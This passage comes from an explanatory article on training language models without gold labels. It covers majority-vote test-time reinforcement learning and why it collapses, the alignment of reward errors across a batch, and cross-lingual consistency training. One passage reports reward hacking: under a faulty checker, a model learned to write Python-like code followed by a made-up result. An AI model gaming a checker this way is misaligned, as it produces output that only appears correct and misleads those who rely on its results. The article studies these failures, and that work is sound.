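He and colleagues attribute the eventual collapse to sharpening. But if training only sharpened the model's initial preference on each question, accuracy would end at the level of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. To fall below its starting accuracy, the model must also start failing questions it used to get right. Rewarding the majority answer can therefore entrench wrong answers to individual questions and also lead the model to a degenerate solution that ignores the questions altogether.

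Whether training collapses depends heavily on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The smallest set also changed the model much less. These results help explain why training on a short test was safe in the original TTRL experiments.

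Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. With only 30 questions, as in AIME 2024, the model soon answers each one the same way every time. All the samples for a question then get the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves every score at 0 and learning stops. A large dataset keeps supplying questions that the model still answers inconsistently, so training keeps pushing it to find a shortcut.

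They also tried three ways to prevent the collapse. Stopping early worked, but they needed gold labels for 1% of the problems to know when to stop. Calculating the votes once, from the original model, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy, which casts some doubt on Zuo and colleagues' claim that training benefits from labels that improve along with the model. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse considerably and needed no gold labels. Yang and colleagues conclude in their survey that safeguards can keep wrong answers from becoming as entrenched, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

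How soon a model collapses depends heavily on what it knew beforehand. In another experiment by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training in reasoning remained stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. The researchers therefore propose a short run of majority-vote training as a test of which models are worth training further. This test took less than a fifth of the computation needed to train all the models with gold labels.

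### Auditing the votes

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used gold labels to check how often the majority answer was wrong on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. They found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

The benefit of training shrinks accordingly. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues report gains of 69 and 25 points for the same model. They also found that majority-vote training reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6% on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie.

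A reward is wrong when an incorrect solution receives 1 or a correct solution receives 0. The table shows Shen and colleagues' counts of individual rewards for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over a full training run on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Right solutions rewarded | Wrong solutions rewarded | Right solutions not rewarded | Wrong solutions not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69,295 | 27,737 | 1,084 | 20,284 |
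| AMC | 15,710 | 14,571 | 221 | 7,898 |

On MATH-500, 29% of the rewards went to wrong solutions, and on AMC, which is harder, 48% did. Correct solutions almost always received a reward, so nearly all the errors were rewards given to wrong solutions.

After majority-vote training, a single answer to one of the 40 AMC questions was right 49.5% of the time, up from 12.4% before. But in 32 attempts per question, the model found the right answer at least once for only 50% of the questions. It had become almost perfectly consistent, nearly always solving half the questions and never solving the other half, which left it no right answers to learn from on that half. A copy trained on gold labels found the right answer at least once for 95% of the questions, so the model was capable of solving most of the ones it missed.

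Overall reward accuracy can be high despite this problem. In one of the runs by Zuo and colleagues on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received 0. As the model becomes more consistent, more of its answers match a wrong majority and are wrongly rewarded.

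Shen and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through training on MATH-500. Reward accuracy was 94.7% in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15, so the rewards did not become more reliable as the model's answers improved. Rewarding wrong answers was the more common error throughout, and it made up 82% of reward errors at the end.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues reduce such errors by running code to check the solutions and giving more votes to those that pass. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reward the most frequent answer only if a computer can verify a formal proof of it. Both methods improve on plain majority voting, but they use a signal from outside the model, so their success doesn't show that agreement alone is enough to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

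## Why wrong majority labels can still improve a model

Majority-vote training corrects some wrong majorities in practice, although it should entrench all of them if each question is considered separately. Wilson and colleagues explain this by considering the whole batch of questions used in each training step, arguing that a wrong label does little harm if the errors on different questions push the model's parameters in unrelated directions.

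### How a batch moves the parameters

A model's parameters are numbers, and each training step changes all of them slightly. The gradient of a quantity is the set of changes, one per parameter, that increases the quantity fastest for a given overall amount of change. For each sampled solution to a question, the program computes the gradient of the solution's log probability and multiplies it by the solution's score, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question. The update is the sum of these products over every solution to every question in the batch.

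The cosine between two updates measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with only two parameters, an update is like a move on a map. If gold labels move the model 10 metres north, and majority vote moves it 9 metres north and 3 metres east, the cosine is 9/√(9² + 3²), or about 0.95.

Since the model uses the same parameters to answer every question, the other questions in a large batch affect its answer to a question far more than that question's own label does. In batches of 64 or more, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They also examined 76 questions from Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch for which the majority answer was wrong. On 82% of them, a small step along the majority-vote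 update would still have made the right answer more likely.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The majority-vote update has a part that points along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + sideways part

Here β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the majority-vote update. Misdirection is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. In the map example, shrinkage is 0.1 and misdirection is 0.3. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes the direction of the update.

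Misdirection mostly cancels out in a large batch if the errors have nothing in common. Such errors add up like steps in random directions, where someone who takes 100 one-metre steps usually ends up about 10 metres from the start. In the same direction, 100 steps would cover 100 metres. Gold gradients from different questions have a small part in common, and in a large enough batch that part dominates the total.

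Let *w* be the share of questions with wrong labels and *B* the number of questions in the batch. Let *r* be the typical size of the sideways error on a wrongly labelled question, divided by the typical size of a gold gradient. The alignment of a set of gradients is roughly the average cosine between pairs of them. If *a* is the alignment of the errors and *g* the alignment of the gold gradients, then

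misdirection² = *w* × *r*² × (1 + (*wB* − 1)*a*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*g*)

For example, suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are the same size, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02, close to the value measured in Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unaligned errors | Misdirection, errors aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
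| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

As the batch grows, the misdirection from unaligned errors falls almost to zero, but aligned errors still leave a misdirection of about 0.30. In a very large batch, a few aligned errors can do more harm than many unaligned ones. With 25,600 questions, the misdirection is only 0.03 when 60% of the labels are wrong and the errors are unaligned, but it is 0.10 when 10% are wrong and the errors are aligned at 0.02.

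The formula doesn't cover shrinkage, which can by itself prevent the model from improving. If the wrong labels cancel the whole gold update, using a larger batch won't recover it.

Alignment between errors on different questions is different from agreement among a model's samples on one question. Most of the samples may give the same wrong answer to a question, and the resulting error can still be unaligned with the errors on other questions.

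### Measurements on five models

To compare the two updates, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of several hundred maths problems and stored a compressed gradient for every solution. They could then calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same solutions.

A cosine of 1 would be too strict a standard, because even two gold updates differ when they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. They also compared gold with gold and majority vote with majority vote across the halves. A standard correction then estimates what the cosine would be without the noise from the choice of questions:

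corrected cosine = (vote with gold) / √((gold with gold) × (vote with vote))

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00.

| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
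| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

In all five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average gold update, as far as the data can show. An estimate of the cosine between them can exceed 1, although the true value can't. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models. One interval extends down to a cosine of 0.92, which would mean an angle of 23 degrees between the updates.

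The alignments explain the agreement. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from majority vote had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as gradients from random rewards.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because gold labels then reward every solution equally and produce no update. On the all-wrong questions, a majority vote can only reward a wrong answer. When the researchers put the omitted questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. But the majority-vote update also moved further in the gold direction, so the angle between the two updates grew only from about 22 to 28 degrees.

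These questions helped even though none of the rewarded answers was right. One possible reason is that both kinds of reward give 0 to a solution without a readable final answer, and a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions lacked one at the start. Both updates may therefore, in part, train the model to finish its solution and put the answer in the required format.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

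The clearest test of the theory keeps the number of wrong rewards the same and changes only which ones are wrong. Wilson and colleagues took gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's solutions and reversed some, either at random or by length. The length rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, so it favoured short solutions on every question.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Alignment of errors | Corrected cosine with gold |
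|---|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 10% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 20% | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Length rule | 10% | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| Length rule | 20% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Length rule | 31% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen solution | 19% | 0.006 | 0.96 |

Reversing 20% of the rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing 20% based on length almost entirely lost it. When the length rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the update moved the model slightly away from the gold direction.

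The result for random reversals follows from arithmetic. When 20% of rewards are reversed, a right solution receives 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The average difference between their rewards falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 40% smaller but points the same way. At 50%, right and wrong solutions receive the same reward on average, so the expected update is zero.

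Only 7.5% of the majority-vote rewards were wrong, partly because, as Zuo and colleagues had observed, a wrong label still correctly gives a reward of 0 to other wrong answers.

Alignment alone doesn't determine how much damage the errors do. The errors of a separately trained reward model, which scores solutions by learned preferences, had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the length rule's, but its corrected cosine was still 0.98. The size of the errors and their direction relative to the gold update evidently matter too.

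Full training runs show a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to an otherwise perfect answer checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. When the checker also accepted any solution containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

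The number of errors the checker made did not reliably predict how training went. Learning levelled off early when the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on both sides of the correct answer. With a lopsided range, training could collapse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers.

Even random errors can do harm in practice, because updates that are right on average can still be too noisy for a particular model to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though the average update should still have pointed in the right direction and been only 60% smaller.

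### When many questions share a wrong answer

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of shared parameters. They used a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, but kept the number per question at one.

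Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. When every question had a different wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%, and the model's accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84%.

Wrong majority labels can still improve a model because training on one question affects its answers to the others. If an answer is rejected on one question, training on that question makes the answer less likely elsewhere too, and if it is accepted, training makes it more likely. Training on the other 63 questions therefore counteracts a wrong answer that is accepted on only one. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

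When all questions shared the same wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose from 13% to 16% on average. This increase is not reliable, because the share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. The learning rate also determined whether wrong answers became more or less common than before training. But at every learning rate where training converged, wrong answers ended up more common when many questions shared them.

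This suggests how majority-vote training can collapse after a good start. If a model begins to give the same final answer to many different questions, that answer wins the vote on all of them. Training on each question then makes the answer more likely on the others, so errors that used to cancel out reinforce each other.

### Repairs on unseen problems

Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, one with gold labels and the other with majority-vote labels. Each step used 256 questions, with 16 solutions per question. After 20 steps, the majority-vote copy's misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24 and its shrinkage was only 0.02, even though the majority was right on only 35% of the questions in that batch.

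They then tested the majority-vote copy on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in its training data. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 answers had become right, while 3 of the 68 right answers had become wrong. Drawing new samples from the same model would correct about 7% of the wrong majority answers, or about 5 of the 66, so chance probably doesn't explain all 13. Since the model had trained on almost none of these problems, the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

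He et al. proved that training on a single question strengthens the model's initial majority answer to it. They also found that training on wrong answers can help on other questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, rewarding the model for confidence in its own solution. On all six, the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong. Yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Its answers to these two had also become right when it trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to change.

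Another experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on two maths competitions.

Cancelling errors can't explain the first of these experiments, because a batch with one question has no other errors to cancel against. He and colleagues suggest that training makes the model favour its leading answers more strongly in general, which helps on any problem where confidence is a good guide to correctness. Better formatting could also help. Either way, a gain on new problems doesn't show that the labels contained useful information about the right answers.

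### What gold labels still add

Even if the two updates agree at each step, they may not produce equally good models. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues compared their two copies on all 500 MATH-500 problems. The majority answer among 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training with gold labels.

The difference was much smaller for single answers. Training on majority labels raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold labels. Majority labels therefore produced 90% of the gold-label gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. This fits the question-by-question account quite well, since most of the benefit came from making single answers match majorities that were already right.

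Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly help. A gap of about four points in majority accuracy on the hardest problems remained after 10 steps, although with so few problems it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it probably comes from something other than errors that average out within a batch.

One candidate is the accumulation of errors from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors at two different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold gradients. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had pointed in unrelated directions. By the same arithmetic as for batches, the errors' shared direction starts to dominate the total after roughly 33 steps (1/0.03) at an average cosine of 0.03, but the training runs lasted only 26 steps.

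The full training runs also used only one model, from a family that can improve even with random rewards. After step 15, the majority-vote copy's outputs became much more varied, and the researchers did not analyse why. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the later collapses that He and colleagues observed, some after hundreds of steps.

Labels from an older version of the model were less useful than fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the trained copy's solutions with the base model's majority answers, which were right almost as often as fresh labels (33% against 35%). The older labels delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. This supports Zuo and colleagues' view that labels should change along with the model. But shrinking the update acts like lowering the learning rate, which may partly explain why training with fixed labels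 was more stable for Shafayat and colleagues.

Wrong labels can do lasting harm when they are fixed in advance. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels taken from its own wrong answers. They first removed about 16% of the labels from an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers because those labels were right. Earlier researchers had used the original dataset to argue that training tolerates completely wrong labels.

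When trained only on wrong labels, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained on right ones, and no better than a copy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and the loss was measurable even at 10%. The share of wrong labels therefore matters over a full run, at least when the labels are fixed and the model sees the same questions several times. Some of the loss could come from having fewer right labels to learn from, since each wrong label replaces a right one.

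### One question or the whole batch

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes. This is a reasonable approximation when a model trains repeatedly on one question, and it usually held in their experiments. When a model trains on a large batch of different questions, training on the others can change the majority answer to a given question, as it did for 13 of the 66 problems. But the other 53 still had wrong majorities after 20 steps.

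Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of a model trained on majority votes. The limit includes the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, but a model can do better than the limit if training on other questions corrects some of its mistakes. Their analysis treats the model that produces the labels as fixed during each update, but the share can change between updates.

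The batch account better explains early gains on new questions, while the question-by-question account better explains why some wrong answers become permanent. Training on the same questions again should make permanent errors more likely, so Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions and labels from the current model. Variety isn't enough, though, since training collapsed on He and colleagues' larger problem sets but not on their smaller ones.

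Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail where many questions share a misconception, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from maths problems, where the models' mistakes had little in common. Suppose a model always adds successive percentage increases, so it calculates two 10% rises as a 20% rise instead of 21%. It would make the same kind of mistake on every question about compound growth, and the wrong labels would all reinforce that method. A larger batch would contain more of these questions, and so more of these errors.

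## Making answers agree across languages

A model may make a mistake in one language but not in another, so translating a question could expose errors that repeated answers in a single language would miss. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train models to remove such conflicts. They give the example of a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia in English but Sydney in Swahili. How the training method combines the two answers determines which one the model gives in both languages after training.

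### The more confident language wins

Their method, Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO), translates a question and its possible answers, then records how probable the original model finds each answer in each language. The objective rewards answers that are probable in the other language and penalises drift from the original model. For English and Swahili, the best solution gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

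in English: P_English(*y*) × P_Swahili(*y*)^β₁

in Swahili: P_Swahili(*y*) × P_English(*y*)^β₂

The strengths β₁ and β₂ control how far the answers in each language move towards those in the other, and both are normally 1. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, and gives Sydney the rest. Multiplying the probabilities across languages gives 0.32 for Canberra and 0.12 for Sydney, so after rescaling, Canberra gets 73% in both languages. If the model had instead given Sydney 90% in Swahili, the products would be 0.08 and 0.18. Sydney would then get 69% in both languages, and training would have made the correct English answer wrong.

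A language in which the model is uncertain has little effect on the product, so the answer usually comes from a language in which it is confident. This helps accuracy if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues checked whether it does for Qwen2.5-14B using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. Average entropy was 0.41 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.98 on the others.

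Liu and colleagues trained five models on 12 languages together, using a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English and by 0.5 to 9.6 points on average in the other languages. For comparison, they also tried *CALM* (2025), which trains a model to give the same answer in every language as it gives in most of them. CALM didn't improve English accuracy in any of the five models, and it improved accuracy in the other languages in only one. Liu and colleagues suspect that near-random answers in the models' weak languages had distorted the majority answer. But the 12 languages didn't include Swahili or Yoruba, because most of the models did no better than chance in them.

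A separate experiment paired English with Swahili and varied the strengths.

| Setting | β₁, β₂ | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy | Consistency (49.4 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follow English | 0.1, 10 | +3.3 | +4.2 | 56.6 |
| Equal strengths | 1, 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Mostly follow Swahili | 10, 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |

The setting that made the model most consistent also damaged its English the most. The setting that followed English worked best, but choosing it requires knowing which language is more accurate, which the consistency score doesn't measure.

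### Pooling the answers to maths problems

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* extends majority-vote training to several languages. The model translates an English maths problem into the other languages and writes 32 solutions in each. A program pools the final answers, giving English the same weight as every other language. Each solution's reward is the logarithm of its answer's share of the pool. If 60% of all solutions end in 18 and 5% end in 20, each solution ending in 18 earns −0.5 and each ending in 20 earns −3.0.

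The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions without gold labels. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after this training on MGSM, a set of school maths problems that people translated into ten languages.

| Language | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4 → 50.3% | 78.6 → 81.8% | 84.2 → 88.4% |
| Spanish | 48.8 → 63.2% | 40.2 → 72.4% | 75.2 → 87.8% |
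| Russian | 46.5 → 55.2% | 37.4 → 76.0% | 44.0 → 88.4% |
| Bengali | 12.0 → 21.2% | 30.0 → 54.8% | 37.6 → 65.6% |
| Telugu | 4.4 → 7.2% | 18.2 → 24.0% | 21.8 → 44.6% |
| Swahili | 2.8 → 5.2% | 19.8 → 17.6% | 40.4 → 49.6% |

Most languages improved, and the largest gains were in languages that started well behind English. The weakest languages gained less in the two smaller models, and Swahili got worse in the 7-billion-parameter one.

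For that model, rewarding only agreement among answers in the same language raised average accuracy by 4.6 points. Pooling the answers from all languages raised it by 15.4 points, and using only the English answers as the target raised it by 16.8. Comparison with English therefore improved accuracy in the other languages but did little for accuracy in English.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse in Spanish and Russian than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. It scored only 49.2% in Chinese, rising to 59.6% after training. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on Chinese versions of problems from GSM8K, the collection that MGSM translates, and it scored 83.6% before consistency training. Training on agreement between English and Chinese raised this to 86.8%. The two tests used different prompts and problems,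 but such a large difference between the scores before training suggests that something other than arithmetic lowered the first one.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that errors in reading the model's final answer, and in the translations themselves, strongly affect MGSM results. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the $5 price, but in the German version every glass after the first does, so four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German. A model that solved both versions correctly would look inconsistent, and consistency training would penalise it.

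### Two views of a web page

The theory behind these methods is older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to find the home pages of university courses. It could judge a page by the words on it or by the words in links to it. They called each set of words a "view" of the page, and assumed that either view alone could classify the page, given enough labelled data.

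They trained one classifier on each view, using 12 labelled pages. Each classifier then labelled the few new pages it was most confident about, and both trained on the enlarged set. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 pages alone. The link classifier's own error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that a weak classifier can become arbitrarily accurate this way if the two views of a page are independent in the same sense as Lewis's witnesses. The first classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the second one's training labels, and the second can still learn if its task is learnable from noisy labels.

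Any set of answers could satisfy the rule in Contrast-Consistent Search, but Blum and Mitchell note that when two views are fully independent, they can always agree on only four labellings: the right labels, the same labels reversed, "yes" for every page and "no" for every page. A starting classifier slightly better than chance is enough to pick out the right one.

### From agreement rates to error rates

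If errors are independent, agreement can even show how accurate each view is. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked out how for yes/no questions. Two views agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the agreement rate is

*a* = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

which rearranges to

2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

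Two views that are each wrong 20% of the time agree 68% of the time, because they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

One agreement rate can't determine two error rates, but three views provide three agreement rates for three unknowns. Write *A*₁₂ for 2*a* − 1 between views 1 and 2, and so on. Then

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = *A*₁₂ × *A*₁₃ / *A*₂₃

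Suppose the views agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, so the three values of *A* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2*e*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first view's error rate is either 10% or 90%. The other two views' error rates are 20% and 30% in the first case, or 80% and 70% in the second. Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well, because swapping true and false in every answer doesn't change how often the views agree. Platanios and colleagues choose the first solution by assuming that every view is better than chance.

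Shared errors make these estimates too optimistic. In the table, every view has a true error rate of 20%, and only the rate at which two views are wrong together varies.

| Both wrong | Agreement | Error rate estimated by assuming independence | Right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 68% | 20% | 94% |
| 12% | 84% | 9% | 86% |
| 20% (all errors shared) | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, the views agree on everything, yet each is still wrong on one question in five.

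Even views designed to make different mistakes can fail to be independent. Platanios and colleagues studied four classifiers from NELL, a system that learned facts from the web and whose developers had worked to make the classifiers' errors independent. The rate at which two classifiers were wrong together averaged 9.2 times the rate that independence predicts.

They therefore also developed a method that allows dependence. Of the error rates that fit the observed agreement, it chooses those that make the errors as independent as possible. On the NELL data, its estimates were within half a percentage point of the true error rates on average. But if all the views made the same errors, they would agree perfectly, and the method would estimate an error rate of zero because that fits the agreement without any dependence. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023)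 raises the underlying objection that the correlation between two classifiers is a separate unknown, which their error rates do not determine.

Training for agreement makes the estimates even less trustworthy, because it can raise the agreement rate without removing errors. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) measured this after training two models with DCO on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of facts it got right in every language rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, and the share it got consistently wrong rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. For OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, these shares rose from 1.7% to 6.4% and from 1.5% to 4.1%. Training therefore spread both right and wrong answers across languages, but right ones more often. Qwen's improvement disappeared when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing from options.

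### How independent are a model's languages?

A model relies on the same parameters and much of the same training data in different languages, so its errors in those languages should overlap. *FirmCORe* (2026) makes it possible to measure this overlap fairly directly. It gave models Chinese profiles of 2,805 pairs of companies, and English translations of them. The models had to judge whether each pair could work together and, if so, how. An answer counted as correct only if all four of its parts were correct.

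| Model | Right in Chinese | Right in English | Same answer in both | Same wrong answer in both | Right, if the answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.6% | 60.1% | 77.3% | 21.5% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 41.5% | 44.1% | 61.7% | 26.1% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.7% | 14.5% | 50.1% | 38.8% | 22% |

If Qwen3.6-27B's errors were independent between languages, it would be wrong in both on about 15% of the pairs. It was wrong in both on 34%, and usually gave the same wrong answer. For all three models, agreement was still some evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence than if the errors had been independent. These figures may overstate the overlap for ordinary facts, because the right answers here are annotators' judgments and some shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

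Errors on true/false claims also overlap heavily across languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,500 claims in eight languages. Accuracy before any correction was about 73%, so if errors in different languages were independent, the models would have misjudged in another language about 27% of the claims they judged correctly in English. They actually misjudged 15.7%.

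The same experiments explain why comparing languages can help anyway. The researchers measured how often a small Llama model scored a true claim higher than a false one. In Arabic this was 52%, barely above chance, but a probe trained on the model's activations reached 87%. The model had encoded which Arabic claims were true but failed to use this in its answers. Shifting and rotating the Arabic activations to line up with the English ones raised the model's own score to 84%. This kind of mistake is specific to one language, so making the model's answers agree with its English ones can correct it.

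A model's answers vary more across languages than across repeated samples in one language. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B difficult science questions. At least one of four answers was right for 70.0% of the questions when the answers came from four randomly chosen languages, and for 65.9% when all four were in English. But the majority answer was right slightly less often with multiple languages (51.7%) than with English alone (53.6%).

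Adding languages may also add fewer independent views than it seems to. *SWORD* (2026) compared which distorted factual statements models judged correctly in different languages. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the results split the languages into a Western group and an Asian group. Ten languages from two such groups could provide closer to two independent views than ten.

### When the minority language is right

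Some facts appear mainly in one language's sources. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models on such facts and finds that they often can't answer in other languages. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), which covers local matters in 31 languages, likewise found that the language of a question substantially affected the answers. For these questions, the answer a model gives in most languages may be wrong.

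Suppose a model is asked a question about Tanzanian history in ten languages. In Swahili, it gives the right name 80% of the time and a more famous wrong name 10% of the time. In each of the other nine, it gives the right name 10% of the time and the famous one 40%. The right name makes up 17% of the pooled answers and the famous one 37%, so training on the pool pushes the Swahili answer towards the mistake. If the model instead guessed at random in the other languages, with no wrong name above 15% in any language, the right name would be the most common answer in the pool.

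DCO would handle the first case better, at least when it compares only Swahili and English with equal strengths. The products are 0.08 for the right name and 0.04 for the famous one, because the model is more confident in Swahili. But with the strengths that worked best on general knowledge, which mostly follow English, the famous name would score higher in both languages and overwrite the correct local answer.

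Answers should sometimes differ across languages. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of someone asking for the emergency number without naming a country. The language of the question is a clue to where the person lives, and 911 is wrong in much of the world. The researchers tested four ways of bringing a model's languages closer together, though none was DCO or pooled voting. All four raised average accuracy on universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it on questions about local customs. One method gained 1.9 points on the universal questions and lost 3.4 on those about local customs.

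Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strongly could erase legitimate differences of this kind. Han and colleagues reduced the loss by adjusting different layers of the network for universal and local knowledge, but could not eliminate it.

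## Making a model's answers agree with its own evaluations

A model's answers can differ between languages, and they can also conflict with its own judgments of them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) named agreement between a model's answers and its judgments of them generator-validator consistency. The generator is the model when it answers, and the validator, or evaluator, is the same model when it judges.

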